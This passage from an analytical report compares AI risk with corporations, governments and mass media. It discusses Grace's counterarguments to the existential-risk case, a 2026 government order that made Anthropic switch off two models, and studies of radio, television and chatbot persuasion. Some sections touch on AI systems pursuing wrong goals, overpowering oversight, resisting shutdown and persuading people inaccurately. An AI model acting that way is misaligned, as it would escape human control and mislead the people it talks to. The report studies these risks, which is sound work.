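Stross and Chiang both used the comparison to play down the risk from AI. Stross saw little sign in 2017 that self-directed AI was coming, and Chiang suggested that billionaires who feared it were imagining a machine with their own attitudes. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), replied that the likeness is real but doesn't support their conclusion. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that doesn't prove fusion power will never exist. Alexander thinks corporations and future AI systems could go wrong in the same way. In his example, everyone at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends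 offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Similarly, an AI system could understand human values without being motivated to follow them.

Several of Alexander's readers thought that he had misread Chiang and that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. That is a fair objection, but Chiang also said that fears of superintelligence need not reflect a real threat, and the comparison doesn't support that claim.

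Corporations pursue profit less strictly than Stross and Chiang suggest. Managers pad their expenses, as the principal-agent literature predicts, and some founders hold enough votes to ignore their other shareholders. Companies also turn down business. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, although the company relies heavily on federal contracts.

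Corporations also illustrate only one of the two training failures that Bengio and colleagues describe, the one in which the measure poorly reflects the intended goal. People know that companies pursue profit, and auditors and courts can read their accounts. In the other failure, an AI system learns the wrong goal from a good measure, and its makers may not know what it is pursuing.

### Whether the argument for AI risk proves too much

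Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, turned the comparison into an objection. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), sets out the usual argument in three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, those systems will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be very bad for people, because human values are hard to specify and training may instil something else.
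3. Such systems would be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power.

Grace then applies the same argument to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give one the full range of human values. They seek power, and they can do things far beyond the ability of any individual. By this reasoning, they should be on course to destroy humanity or permanently take over. She writes that corporations do cause real problems, but that people don't generally consider those problems existentially deadly. If an argument leads to a false conclusion when applied to a similar case, something must be wrong with it.

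The objection works only if organisations are a fair comparison for AI systems, and Grace has a separate reason to think they are. She argues that human power comes mostly from people sharing what they know. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, so she doesn't expect an AI system somewhat cleverer than one person to invent better weapons by itself.

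Grace anticipates the obvious reply that corporations are made of people who can restrain them, or are not clever or coherent enough to take over. If that is why they are safe, she says, the argument about AI has to mention those differences and show that AI systems lack the same limits. This is a reasonable demand. The first two steps of the argument apply to corporations fairly well. The corporate version fails mainly at the third, because no corporation could overpower everyone else. The objection therefore does not refute the case for AI risk, but it shows that imperfect goals are not enough to establish it. The parody about dictators had much the same effect. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

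Corporations could not have destroyed humanity and left anyone to report it, so their smaller failures are better evidence of the danger they pose. People have recovered from most of those failures.

Several differences do seem to matter at the third step. Walmart, the world's largest private employer, has about 2.1 million workers, or one person in every 4,000. They sleep, resign, talk to journalists and want different things. Adding people also helps with some kinds of work much more than others. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed the moves and voted on them. He won, although he had lost a match to a single computer two years earlier. A corporation can do many more things at once than one person, but on a problem it can't divide up, it may do no better than its best employee. An AI system might not have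 this limit, and many copies of it could run at once, all sharing the same goals. Even Grace guesses that AI systems would coordinate better than people do.

Corporations are also slow, as Stross's label implies. A board may meet only a few times a year, which gives legislators and journalists time to notice what a company is doing. Software that acts in seconds would give them much less time.

Humanity has survived governments as well as corporations, but the record of governments is much less comforting. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman treats both as artificial agents that people built to outlast individual humans and make decisions for them, and he thinks societies have been handing power to them for centuries. Governments are the more powerful of the two. In the twentieth century they fought two world wars, caused famines that killed tens of millions of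 people, and built enough nuclear weapons to endanger everyone. If the greatest danger comes from the most powerful agents, governments are a better analogy for superintelligence than corporations are.

Governments may also be why corporations have behaved as well as they have. No major state lets a company keep nuclear weapons or an army that could rival its own. We therefore have little idea how modern corporations would behave without states to restrain them, though the East India Company's conduct in Bengal suggests they might behave badly. We could rely on the corporate record as a guide to AI only if some institution could restrain AI systems as states restrain firms.

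A more hopeful argument is that people in a firm can serve customers well even if they care very little about them. A bakery's owner wants profit and its staff want wages, and customers still get good bread. The baker doesn't need to have the right values, because customers can go elsewhere, inspectors can close the shop and courts can make people pay their bills. AI systems with goals of their own might do useful work under the same constraints, particularly while people own nearly all the property and can hire one system to check another.

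The bakery serves its customers well because baking pays better than robbery. A baker who could safely rob every customer would have much less reason to bake, and a sufficiently capable AI system might be in that position. Customers also have to be able to tell good bread from bad. Even now, people can't always judge the quality of an AI system's answers, as in the experiment where training made a system more convincing but no more accurate.

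### Counting companies and countries

Whether companies have outgrown countries depends partly on how their size is measured. In 2000 Sarah Anderson and John Cavanagh, of the Institute for Policy Studies in Washington, compared companies' sales with countries' gross domestic product (GDP) and reported that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations. In 2002 UNCTAD, the United Nations agency for trade and development, counted only 29 because it measured companies by value added. In 2016 the campaign group Global Justice Now compared companies' revenue with governments' revenue and counted 69.

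Comparing a company's sales with a country's GDP credits the company with its suppliers' work. GDP is the sum of value added, which is what each firm sells minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $4. Their sales add up to $7, but GDP counts only the $4 worth of bread they produced together.

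Walmart's revenue is much larger than its value added, which matters when comparing it with a state such as Spain. Global Justice Now's ranking of countries and companies, which used figures for 2015, placed Walmart tenth, just ahead of Spain. Walmart took in $482 billion that year and paid about $361 billion for the goods it sold. Its value added was less than the remaining $121 billion, because it also bought things like electricity and advertising.

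| Comparison for 2015 | Walmart | Spain | Walmart as a share of Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue and government revenue | $482 billion | $474 billion | 102% |
| Company revenue and GDP | $482 billion | About $1,200 billion | 40% |
| Value added and GDP | At most $121 billion | About $1,200 billion | 10% |

Value added is clearly the right measure of an economy's size. Comparing a company's revenue with a government's makes some sense as a way to compare how much money each handles. But three quarters of Walmart's revenue went straight to suppliers, and its operating profit was about $24 billion. Much of a government's revenue is also already committed, though a government can change the law or raise taxes.

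According to UNCTAD, the value added of the hundred largest multinationals rose from 3.5 percent of world GDP in 1990 to 4.3 percent in 2000, which is still far from overtaking states. Individual firms also often disappear. By Stross's figures, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 by 2017, largely because companies buy one another.

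Market valuations make an even worse comparison. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove, more than Belgium produces in a year. But a valuation reflects all the profits investors expect a company to make in the future, while GDP covers a single year.

None of these calculations measures power directly. Unlike Walmart, Spain can tax people, imprison them and deploy soldiers. To see what rich companies and governments can do to each other, we have to look at cases where they fought.

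### United Fruit and Standard Oil

In 1950 the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower, made about $65 million in profit, roughly twice the revenue of Guatemala's government. It was the country's largest landowner and controlled the main railway and the only sizable Atlantic port. In 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz passed a land reform that let the state take uncultivated land from large estates and give it to peasants. United Fruit left most of its land idle. The government offered about $628,000 in bonds for the first large tract, based on the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded nearly $16 million on the company's behalf.

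United Fruit lobbied hard in Washington and paid for journalists to tour Guatemala and report on the communist threat. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, and his brother Allen, the head of the CIA, had both been partners in a law firm that represented the company. In June 1954 a few hundred exiles whom the CIA had armed and trained crossed the border under Carlos Castillo Armas. The exiles were too weak to win a war, but Guatemala's officers believed that the United States would invade if they fought back, so they abandoned Árbenz, who resigned on 27 June. Castillo Armas took power and reversed the land reform.

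Historians disagree about how much the company mattered. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, in *Bitter Fruit* (1982), treat its lobbying as a main cause of the coup. Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope* (1991), thinks American officials acted mainly out of fear of communism and that the company's interests were secondary. José Manuel Fortuny, a Guatemalan communist leader who was close to Árbenz, told Gleijeses, "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas."

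Later events support Gleijeses, since the American government was willing to break up United Fruit even after overthrowing President Árbenz, who had taken the company's land. On 2 July 1954, five days after Árbenz resigned, the US Justice Department sued the company for monopolising the banana trade. Officials had earlier delayed the case for foreign policy reasons. In 1958 the company agreed to create a competitor out of its own assets.

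The United States had already broken up a larger company, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, which controlled about 90 percent of American oil refining around 1880. Standard Oil obtained secret discounts from railways and bought or ruined its rivals. Congress banned such monopolies with the Sherman Act of 1890. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the local Standard company to leave the trust through which Rockefeller and his partners ran the business. They kept the business going by reorganising it under the laws of New Jersey, which had recently begun to let one company own others. The federal government sued in 1906, and on 15 May 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve the company, which had to give up 33 subsidiaries.

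Standard Oil obeyed the ruling, since it had no force to resist with and its property rights depended on the same courts that had ruled against it. But the government's victory came 21 years after the Sherman Act, and new oilfields and competitors had already cut the company's share of refining to about 64 percent. Shareholders received stock in each of the separate companies, which together turned out to be worth more than the original company. Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998) puts Rockefeller's fortune at $300 million in 1911 and $900 million two years later. Two of the largest successors, Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999.

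Standard Oil is the stronger evidence about what a state can do to a firm on its own territory. Guatemala is weaker evidence of corporate power than it first appears, because the company won only by getting a stronger state to act for it, and that state had its own reasons. This did not help the Guatemalans, since a foreign company's ally can overthrow a small country's government as completely as the company could.

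An AI counterpart to United Fruit would be a company, or an AI system, that gets its way abroad by persuading a powerful government that their interests coincide. The Standard Oil case shows a limit of the analogy, because the US government took 21 years to break up the company. A delay like that lets an oil monopoly keep overcharging people, but it could let an AI system become too capable to regulate.

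### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government moved much faster. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale (Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026), so it turned the models off for everyone.

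The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the evidence it had seen consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other companies' models could also do. Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding and argued that the standard behind it would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

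In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and by 1 July both models were back. Bove reports that in return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Anthropic had earlier resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not have liked the risk that officials could turn off its products at any time.

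On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after officials approved in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amount to licensing, although an executive order of 2 June had stated that it did not authorise licensing. Conner pointed out in an October article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), that the government still had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

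One of the world's most valuable private companies disabled a product with hundreds of millions of users because of a letter. Unlike Standard Oil, it did not wait for a court. This is very clear evidence that states can still control the firms that build AI.

The order's legal basis was much shakier than its result. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law, which normally governs transfers of sensitive technology, not the use of a product. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the government had rescinded the rule that would have covered the models' underlying files in May 2025. The order was also secret, as Just Security notes in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to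 stop a dangerous model, but he worries that a president with this power and no published rules could favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested. If he is right, the state's power over AI companies protects the public only to the extent that the public can control how it is used.

Users in other countries had no say either. The order was aimed at them, and their governments could not block or appeal it. Their position was closer to Guatemala's than to Washington's, although they lost only access to a product, for less than three weeks.

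The episode provides much less evidence about controlling an AI system that resists. Anthropic switched the models off on computers where it controlled access, and the models did nothing to prevent it. If Anthropic had published the models' files, as some developers do, anyone with enough computing power could have kept a copy running, and a letter to the company would have come too late to stop them.

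## What studies of new media show about changed values

Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 because the US government ordered it to and its staff were willing to obey. An AI system that could change what people want might never face such an order, because nobody able to give one would want to. People who worry about this compare AI to printing, radio, television and social media. They argue that each medium changed what large numbers of people believed and wanted, without anyone using force, and that a persuasive AI system could do the same more thoroughly.

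People who make this comparison tend to conflate opinions with values. An opinion, such as which candidate would manage the economy better, can change as soon as someone hears a new fact. A value, such as caring about the poor or about national glory, is what makes that fact matter to them. The worry about AI mostly concerns values, while most research on persuasion measures opinions or behaviour.

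The historical evidence is still better for new media than for conquerors or trading companies, because economists have compared people who got a new medium with neighbours who went without. Access differed because of hills, political favours and the slow spread of cable.

### Printing and the witch trials

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the history of printing to argue against the idea that more information leads people to the truth. The press helped spread science, but it also spread the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for finding and prosecuting witches. Its author, the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer, had tried to prosecute a group of women in Innsbruck in 1485, but the local bishop stopped the trial and told him to leave. Kramer then wrote the book, which went through nearly thirty editions by 1670. Europe's witch hunts killed some 40,000 to 50,000 people. By contrast,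 Copernicus's 1543 book arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun did not sell out its first printing of about 400 copies.

But sales are a poor measure of influence. For *The Book Nobody Read* (2004), the astronomer Owen Gingerich examined about 600 surviving copies of Copernicus's book, many of them full of notes by the leading astronomers of the day. Kramer, like Copernicus, wrote in Latin, and his intended readers were judges and clergy. His book could do great harm by teaching a few thousand officials what to look for, even if it changed nobody's values.

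Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao tested the connection in *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (2024), using records from 553 cities between 1400 and 1679. They found that cities were more likely to hold trials after new editions of the manual appeared and after neighbouring cities had begun their own. This supports Harari, but printers presumably preferred to print books that people nearby already wanted to buy, so some of the association may reflect demand from people who already feared witches.

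The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the printed *Malleus* caused the witch hunts, since printers issued no new edition between about 1520 and 1574, and the worst hunts began in the 1560s. Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ, who collected data on more than 43,000 accused people for *Witch Trials* (2018), attribute the hunts to competition between Catholic and Protestant churches, each wanting to show that it could protect people from Satan. Spain also had printing presses, but its Inquisition warned judges in 1538 not to believe everything in the *Malleus*, and Spanish courts executed relatively few witches.

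Harari would accept much of this, since he credits the success of science to institutions that checked claims and corrected errors, rather than to the printing press. He also thinks AI is more dangerous than printing because it can write books and decide which ones to promote, which a press could not do.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Miller's examples of media changing people's values include Nazi, Stalinist and North Korean propaganda, but the case closest to AI is Facebook in Myanmar. By Miller's account, Facebook's ranking software learned that posts expressing fear of and contempt for the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, kept users on the site, so it showed people more of them, until many users could see mass violence as self-defence. Harari gives a similar account and emphasises that the software, rather than a human editor, selected which posts to promote.

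In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most users thought of it as the internet, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. Reuters found that in early 2015, when Facebook already had millions of users in Myanmar, only two of the people reviewing problem posts could speak Burmese. According to the *New York Times*, as many as 700 military personnel worked on a covert propaganda operation that used pages that appeared to be about pop stars and other celebrities. In November 2018 Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to keep people from using its platform to incite violence.

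The role of the ranking software is less certain. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that the software had amplified hatred of the Rohingya and contributed substantially to the atrocities. Amnesty relied partly on internal company documents, including acknowledgements that features designed to increase engagement helped hate speech to flourish, but many of the documents concerned the platform in general. The UN mission called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company could not supply figures for Myanmar. Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how much violence would have happened without Facebook.

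There would certainly have been some violence against the Rohingya without Facebook. Army operations had driven about 200,000 Rohingya out of Myanmar in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, and a 1982 law denied most of them citizenship. In 2017 soldiers did most of the killing, under orders. Facebook probably made it easier for the army to win public support for an old policy. That is a serious harm, but it is weaker evidence than Miller suggests for the claim that software can give a population new values.

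### Comparing people on two sides of a hill

Comparing people who use a medium with people who don't isn't enough to show what would have happened without it. Someone who listens to a party's radio station probably liked the party already. Ideally, a researcher would hand out radios by lottery, so that listeners and non-listeners differed only by chance.

A natural experiment uses an accident of history or geography in place of random assignment. For example, two villages may be the same distance from a transmitter, but a hill blocks the signal to one of them. If there are hundreds of such pairs, and the villages in each pair are otherwise alike, a consistent difference in behavior is probably due to the broadcasts.

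When a medium arrives in different places at different times, researchers can estimate its effect by comparing how values change in places with and without it. Suppose the share of women who think a husband may beat his wife falls from 60 to 45 percent in villages that get television, and from 60 to 55 percent in villages that don't. The five-point fall in the second group is an estimate of what would have happened without television, so the estimated effect of television is the other ten points.

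Both methods assume that the accident has nothing to do with the outcome. If cable companies connect the villages that are modernising fastest, television will appear to have caused changes that were already under way. Researchers therefore check whether the villages differed before the medium arrived. They may also run a placebo test to see whether a second station with different programmes had the same apparent effect. If it did, the villages separated by the hills probably differed in some other way.

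### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

German radio is especially informative because control of the broadcasts changed while the transmitters stayed in place. From 1929 the democratic government broadcast political news that favoured its own side and mostly kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same stations campaigned for him in the election of 5 March.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals before and after the Nazis took control of broadcasting. While the democratic government controlled the radio, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was better. In the 1933 campaign, after about five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, the effect reversed. Radio later helped the party recruit members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities.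 The Nazis had already won 37 percent of the vote in July 1932 despite hostile broadcasts, so radio can't explain their rise, but it seems to have slowed it and then helped Hitler secure power.

The Rwandan case is about killing, and researchers have debated it for longer. Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a popular radio station that Hutu extremists had set up the year before, called Tutsi people cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. Because Rwanda is extremely hilly, the signal reached only about a tenth of the area of the typical village.

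*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared Rwandan villages' coverage by a radio station that called for genocide with the number of people prosecuted for violence in each village. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for less organised attacks. An increase in coverage of one standard deviation, about 23 percentage points, was associated with 12 to 13 percent more participants. Another national station, which did not call for genocide in the same way, had no such effect.

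Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 percent, to RTLM. Much of the influence seems to have been indirect. Of some 22,000 extra people in organised violence, only about 6,000 came from the direct effect of coverage in their own village. The other 16,000 came from coverage in neighbouring villages, probably because militia members who heard the broadcasts there recruited in nearby villages.

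The political scientist Scott Straus doubts the popular view that radio drove Rwandans to murder. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he reports a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators chosen at random in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered whether radio had led them to take part, about 85 percent said no. None named radio as their main reason. Most had joined after a local official or a group of violent men came to their door or stopped them at a market. The most extreme surviving broadcasts also date from mid-May or later, when most of the victims were already dead.

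These findings conflict less than they seem to. If radio accounted for 10 percent of participation, other causes accounted for the other 90 percent, and 15 percent of Straus's respondents said that radio had led them to take part. The recruiters who came to the door may have listened to the radio even if the men they recruited did not. Straus also found that perpetrators who said radio had incited them tended to have committed more violence, although they may have been the most extreme to begin with.

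Gordon Danning, who worked for the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), raises a more technical objection in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018), which is that having a signal is different from listening to it. Farmers may have carried radios up to hillside fields where reception was better. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. In the German study, the researchers could check signal strength against local radio subscriptions, but there were no comparable records for Rwandan villages.

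This objection may point to a larger effect. If people in villages with a poor signal heard the broadcasts anyway, the villages differed less in what people heard than the map suggests, so comparing them would tend to understate RTLM's influence. Danning's second test is stronger evidence. Adding radio reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions of participation in villages left out of the calculation. A real cause can fail that test if it is small compared with the others, but the result is a reason to be less confident in the 10 percent figure. A 2017 study by Hollie Nyseth Brehm is another reason, because it used larger districts and found no significant link between coverage and killing.

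Danning announced the article in FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*. The headline goes further than the article, which accepts that most researchers think RTLM had at least some effect.

It is also unclear whether RTLM changed anyone's values. The broadcasts told listeners that Tutsi people were enemies, and that the government would not punish anyone for killing them or taking their property. The second message would be enough for a man who already wanted his neighbour's land. Many of Straus's respondents said they had obeyed the authorities, and some thought the broadcasts were meant for officials rather than for them. An AI system trying to get people to do terrible things might likewise have more success convincing them that everyone else had agreed than changing their values.

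### Television in India and Brazil

Studies of television provide better evidence about values, because they concern family life and cover longer periods. In *The Power of TV* (2009), the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster used annual interviews with 2,700 households in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during those years. Soon afterwards, women there accepted fewer reasons for a husband to beat his wife, were less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and had more say in household decisions. They also had fewer pregnancies. Jensen and Oster reported that within two years cable closed between 45 and 70 percent of the gap between rural and urban attitudes.

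Part of that result has held up. In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) mostly reproduced the published figures from the original data, but they found no effect on women without schooling, who made up 54 percent of the sample. They also found that the published paper misdescribed one of the questions about beating. The paper said it concerned a wife whose family failed to provide expected jewellery or money, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that question, the effect on attitudes to violence was smaller and only marginally significant. Cable made no difference to the number of women who rejected beating in every situation.

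Only 21 villages gained cable, so the study was also too small to measure modest effects reliably. The women's answers may be unreliable too, because someone who has watched urban families on television may learn what an educated interviewer hopes to hear. That would not explain the number of pregnancies as easily.

Brazil offers a much larger test, which measures births instead of the attitudes people report to interviewers. The average number of children per woman fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, although the government had no policy of limiting births and for a time banned advertising for contraceptives. During those years, tens of millions of people watched the evening soap operas of one network, Rede Globo. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined 115 of these soap operas and found that 72 percent of the leading female characters aged 50 or under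 had no children and 21 percent had only one.

The television network Globo reached different parts of Brazil in different years, partly because governments handed out broadcasting licences as political favours. La Ferrara and colleagues found that a woman living within range of its signal was about 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, a 6 percent drop from the average. Two more years of schooling had a similar effect. The drop did not appear before the signal arrived.

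Globo's soap operas, rather than television in general, seem to have reduced births. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births. Parents within range of Globo were more likely to name children after characters in that year's soap operas, and births fell more among women close in age to the heroines. Most of Brazil's fall in fertility must still have had other causes, because the average number of children per woman dropped by about a third between 1980 and 1991, and a 6 percent fall is only a small part of that.

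### The same medium, different results

A medium's effect depended heavily on who controlled the content. German radio first hurt the Nazis, then helped them within a few years once they controlled it, often with the same listeners. In East Germany, most people could watch West German television, but those around Dresden could barely get a signal. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that access to Western television made East Germans more satisfied with the communist government. They think people watched it mainly for entertainment, which made life under the regime easier to bear.

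The audience mattered too, and in no consistent way.

| Medium | Where the effect was strongest | Where it was weaker, absent or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi radio after 1933 | Places with a long history of anti-Semitism | Reversed in places where anti-Semitism had been low |
| RTLM in Rwanda | Villages with little schooling and a small Tutsi minority | Weaker in villages with more schooling or more Tutsi people |
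| Cable television in India | Women with some schooling | Absent among women with none |
| Soap operas in Brazil | Poorer and less educated women, and those aged 25 to 44 | Absent among women aged 15 to 24 |

The German result is the most reassuring. In places with little history of antisemitism, Nazi radio propaganda made people less likely to denounce their neighbours. This suggests that broadcasts mostly strengthen inclinations people already have, and can backfire on those who lack them. But a radio station has to send everyone the same message, whereas an AI system can talk to each person differently and drop an argument that isn't working, so it could avoid some of this backlash. The history of broadcasting tells us little about how much difference that would make.

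### Value change and value corruption

Many people would welcome the changes in values that television seems to have caused in India and Brazil. But if liking the result is enough to make a change good, "value corruption" just means a change we dislike. This report instead defines value corruption as a change in people's values that they would have rejected beforehand and that serves someone else's ends.

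Neither part is enough alone. A slaveholder in 1780 would have rejected the idea of becoming an abolitionist, but we don't think a pamphlet that converted him corrupted him. The second part rules out changes that nobody intended, but the pamphlet's author intended this one. Several of Globo's writers, who were in political trouble with the military government, also used their plots to promote ideas such as women's independence.

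Whether a changed value is still a person's own seems to depend on how the change came about. The philosopher John Christman suggested a useful test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted its development had they been paying attention to it. The slaveholder can reread the pamphlet, see how it persuaded him and still agree with it. A Brazilian woman who learned that soap operas had made small families look attractive to her might well not mind. A Rwandan who joined in because RTLM said the Tutsi were about to attack, and later learned that the station had invented or exaggerated the threat, would have good reason to feel used.

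Advanced AI could make the test hard to apply. A system that can change people's values might also change their opinion of its methods, so their approval afterwards would prove little. Miller makes this point about cults, whose members may sincerely believe they chose freely. One safeguard is to ask people in advance which kinds of influence they would accept. Another is to make sure some people remain outside the system's influence for comparison, like the villages behind the hills.

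People's behaviour may improve without their values changing. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck reported a year-long field experiment in Rwanda in which some communities listened to a radio soap opera about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation group became more willing to voice dissent and to cooperate, and changed their view of what other people considered acceptable, but their own beliefs hardly changed. In nearly all the studies above, this result would be hard to distinguish from a change in values.

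### Alarms over novels, radio and comics

People who find history reassuring cite different precedents. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, describes how people have repeatedly feared that a new medium was ruining the young. Eighteenth-century critics worried about an addiction to novels. In 1941 the American doctor Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to films and radio crime dramas. Television, video games and smartphones each caused similar worry.

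Orben sees a cycle with four stages. People become alarmed about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. Scientists have no general theory to work from, so they start again with basic questions about how many hours children spend on it. Before they can give useful advice, attention shifts to a newer technology, and the cycle begins again.

The panic over comic books shows how badly studies of new media can go wrong. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) that comics encouraged juvenile delinquency. The US Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a strict code to protect themselves. Carol Tilley, a historian of libraries and comics, later examined Wertham's papers and showed in *Seducing the Innocent* (2012) that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence, including what his young patients had said.

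These cases show that widespread alarm is poor evidence of harm. Respected doctors have been alarmed about nearly every new medium, so the alarm many of them now feel about AI is weak evidence that it is harmful. Claims that chatbots are corrupting the young need better evidence than Preston or Wertham produced.

The failed alarms don't show that new media have no effects, and some alarms, such as those about radio in 1930s Germany, were justified. Critics often feared the wrong effect. In Brazil, for example, almost nobody would have predicted that the main effect of soap operas would be fewer births. Some alarms may have prevented part of the harm by leading to rules for broadcasters. Media alarms were mostly about how people would react to content made by other people, whereas part of the alarm about AI is about what the systems themselves might pursue.

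Later judgments of a technology can also be unreliable. One reader, replying to an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, argued that people accept older inventions because they were born after them, not because humanity weighed them up and approved. This argument is stronger for media than for looms, because if television changed what people value, people who now say it turned out fine are judging it by values it helped to form. They may still be right, but a critic from 1950 might look at the same world and say that the fears had come true.

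### Experiments on AI persuasion

With AI, researchers can randomly assign who is exposed to the technology. They typically ask people for their view on an issue, have some of them talk to a chatbot that is trying to change it, and then ask again. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or an AI system. When the system knew a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

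The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. A conversation of about nine minutes was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. When the researchers combined every technique that worked, they moved people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Giving people many facts and claims worked best, while tailoring the argument to the individual added very little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

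Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI chatbots could sway voters during real election campaigns (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where opinions of the candidates were less fixed, the shift was around 10 points. Lin and colleagues put the larger American effect at roughly four times that of typical campaign advertisements in earlier elections.

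These effects fade, but not completely. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again after a month, 36 to 42 percent of the original change remained. Someone who had moved 10 points after one short conversation would still be about 4 points from where they started. However, the participants were paid to have the conversation, while people outside an experiment can close the chat. In an election, each side can also use its own chatbot.

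In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used a chatbot to argue against conspiracy theories. Belief in them fell by about 20 percent, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The direction of the change again depends on who gives the instructions, so a government could use much the same method to talk people out of a true belief.

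All these experiments measured opinions, such as support for a policy or candidate. Moving someone 10 points towards a politician mostly means giving them new reasons to think the politician will do what they already want. None of the experiments shows that a chatbot can change what people want from politics.

An experiment on the social network X comes a little closer to the problem Miller describes. Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues paid nearly 5,000 American users to spend seven weeks in 2023 with either a chronological feed or one selected by the company's software (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched to the selected feed became more conservative on several current issues, but not more attached to a party. Those who switched to the chronological feed did not become less conservative. They had begun to follow conservative activists whom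 the software showed them, and they kept following those activists after the switch. A harmful influence of this kind could be hard to undo by turning the system off.

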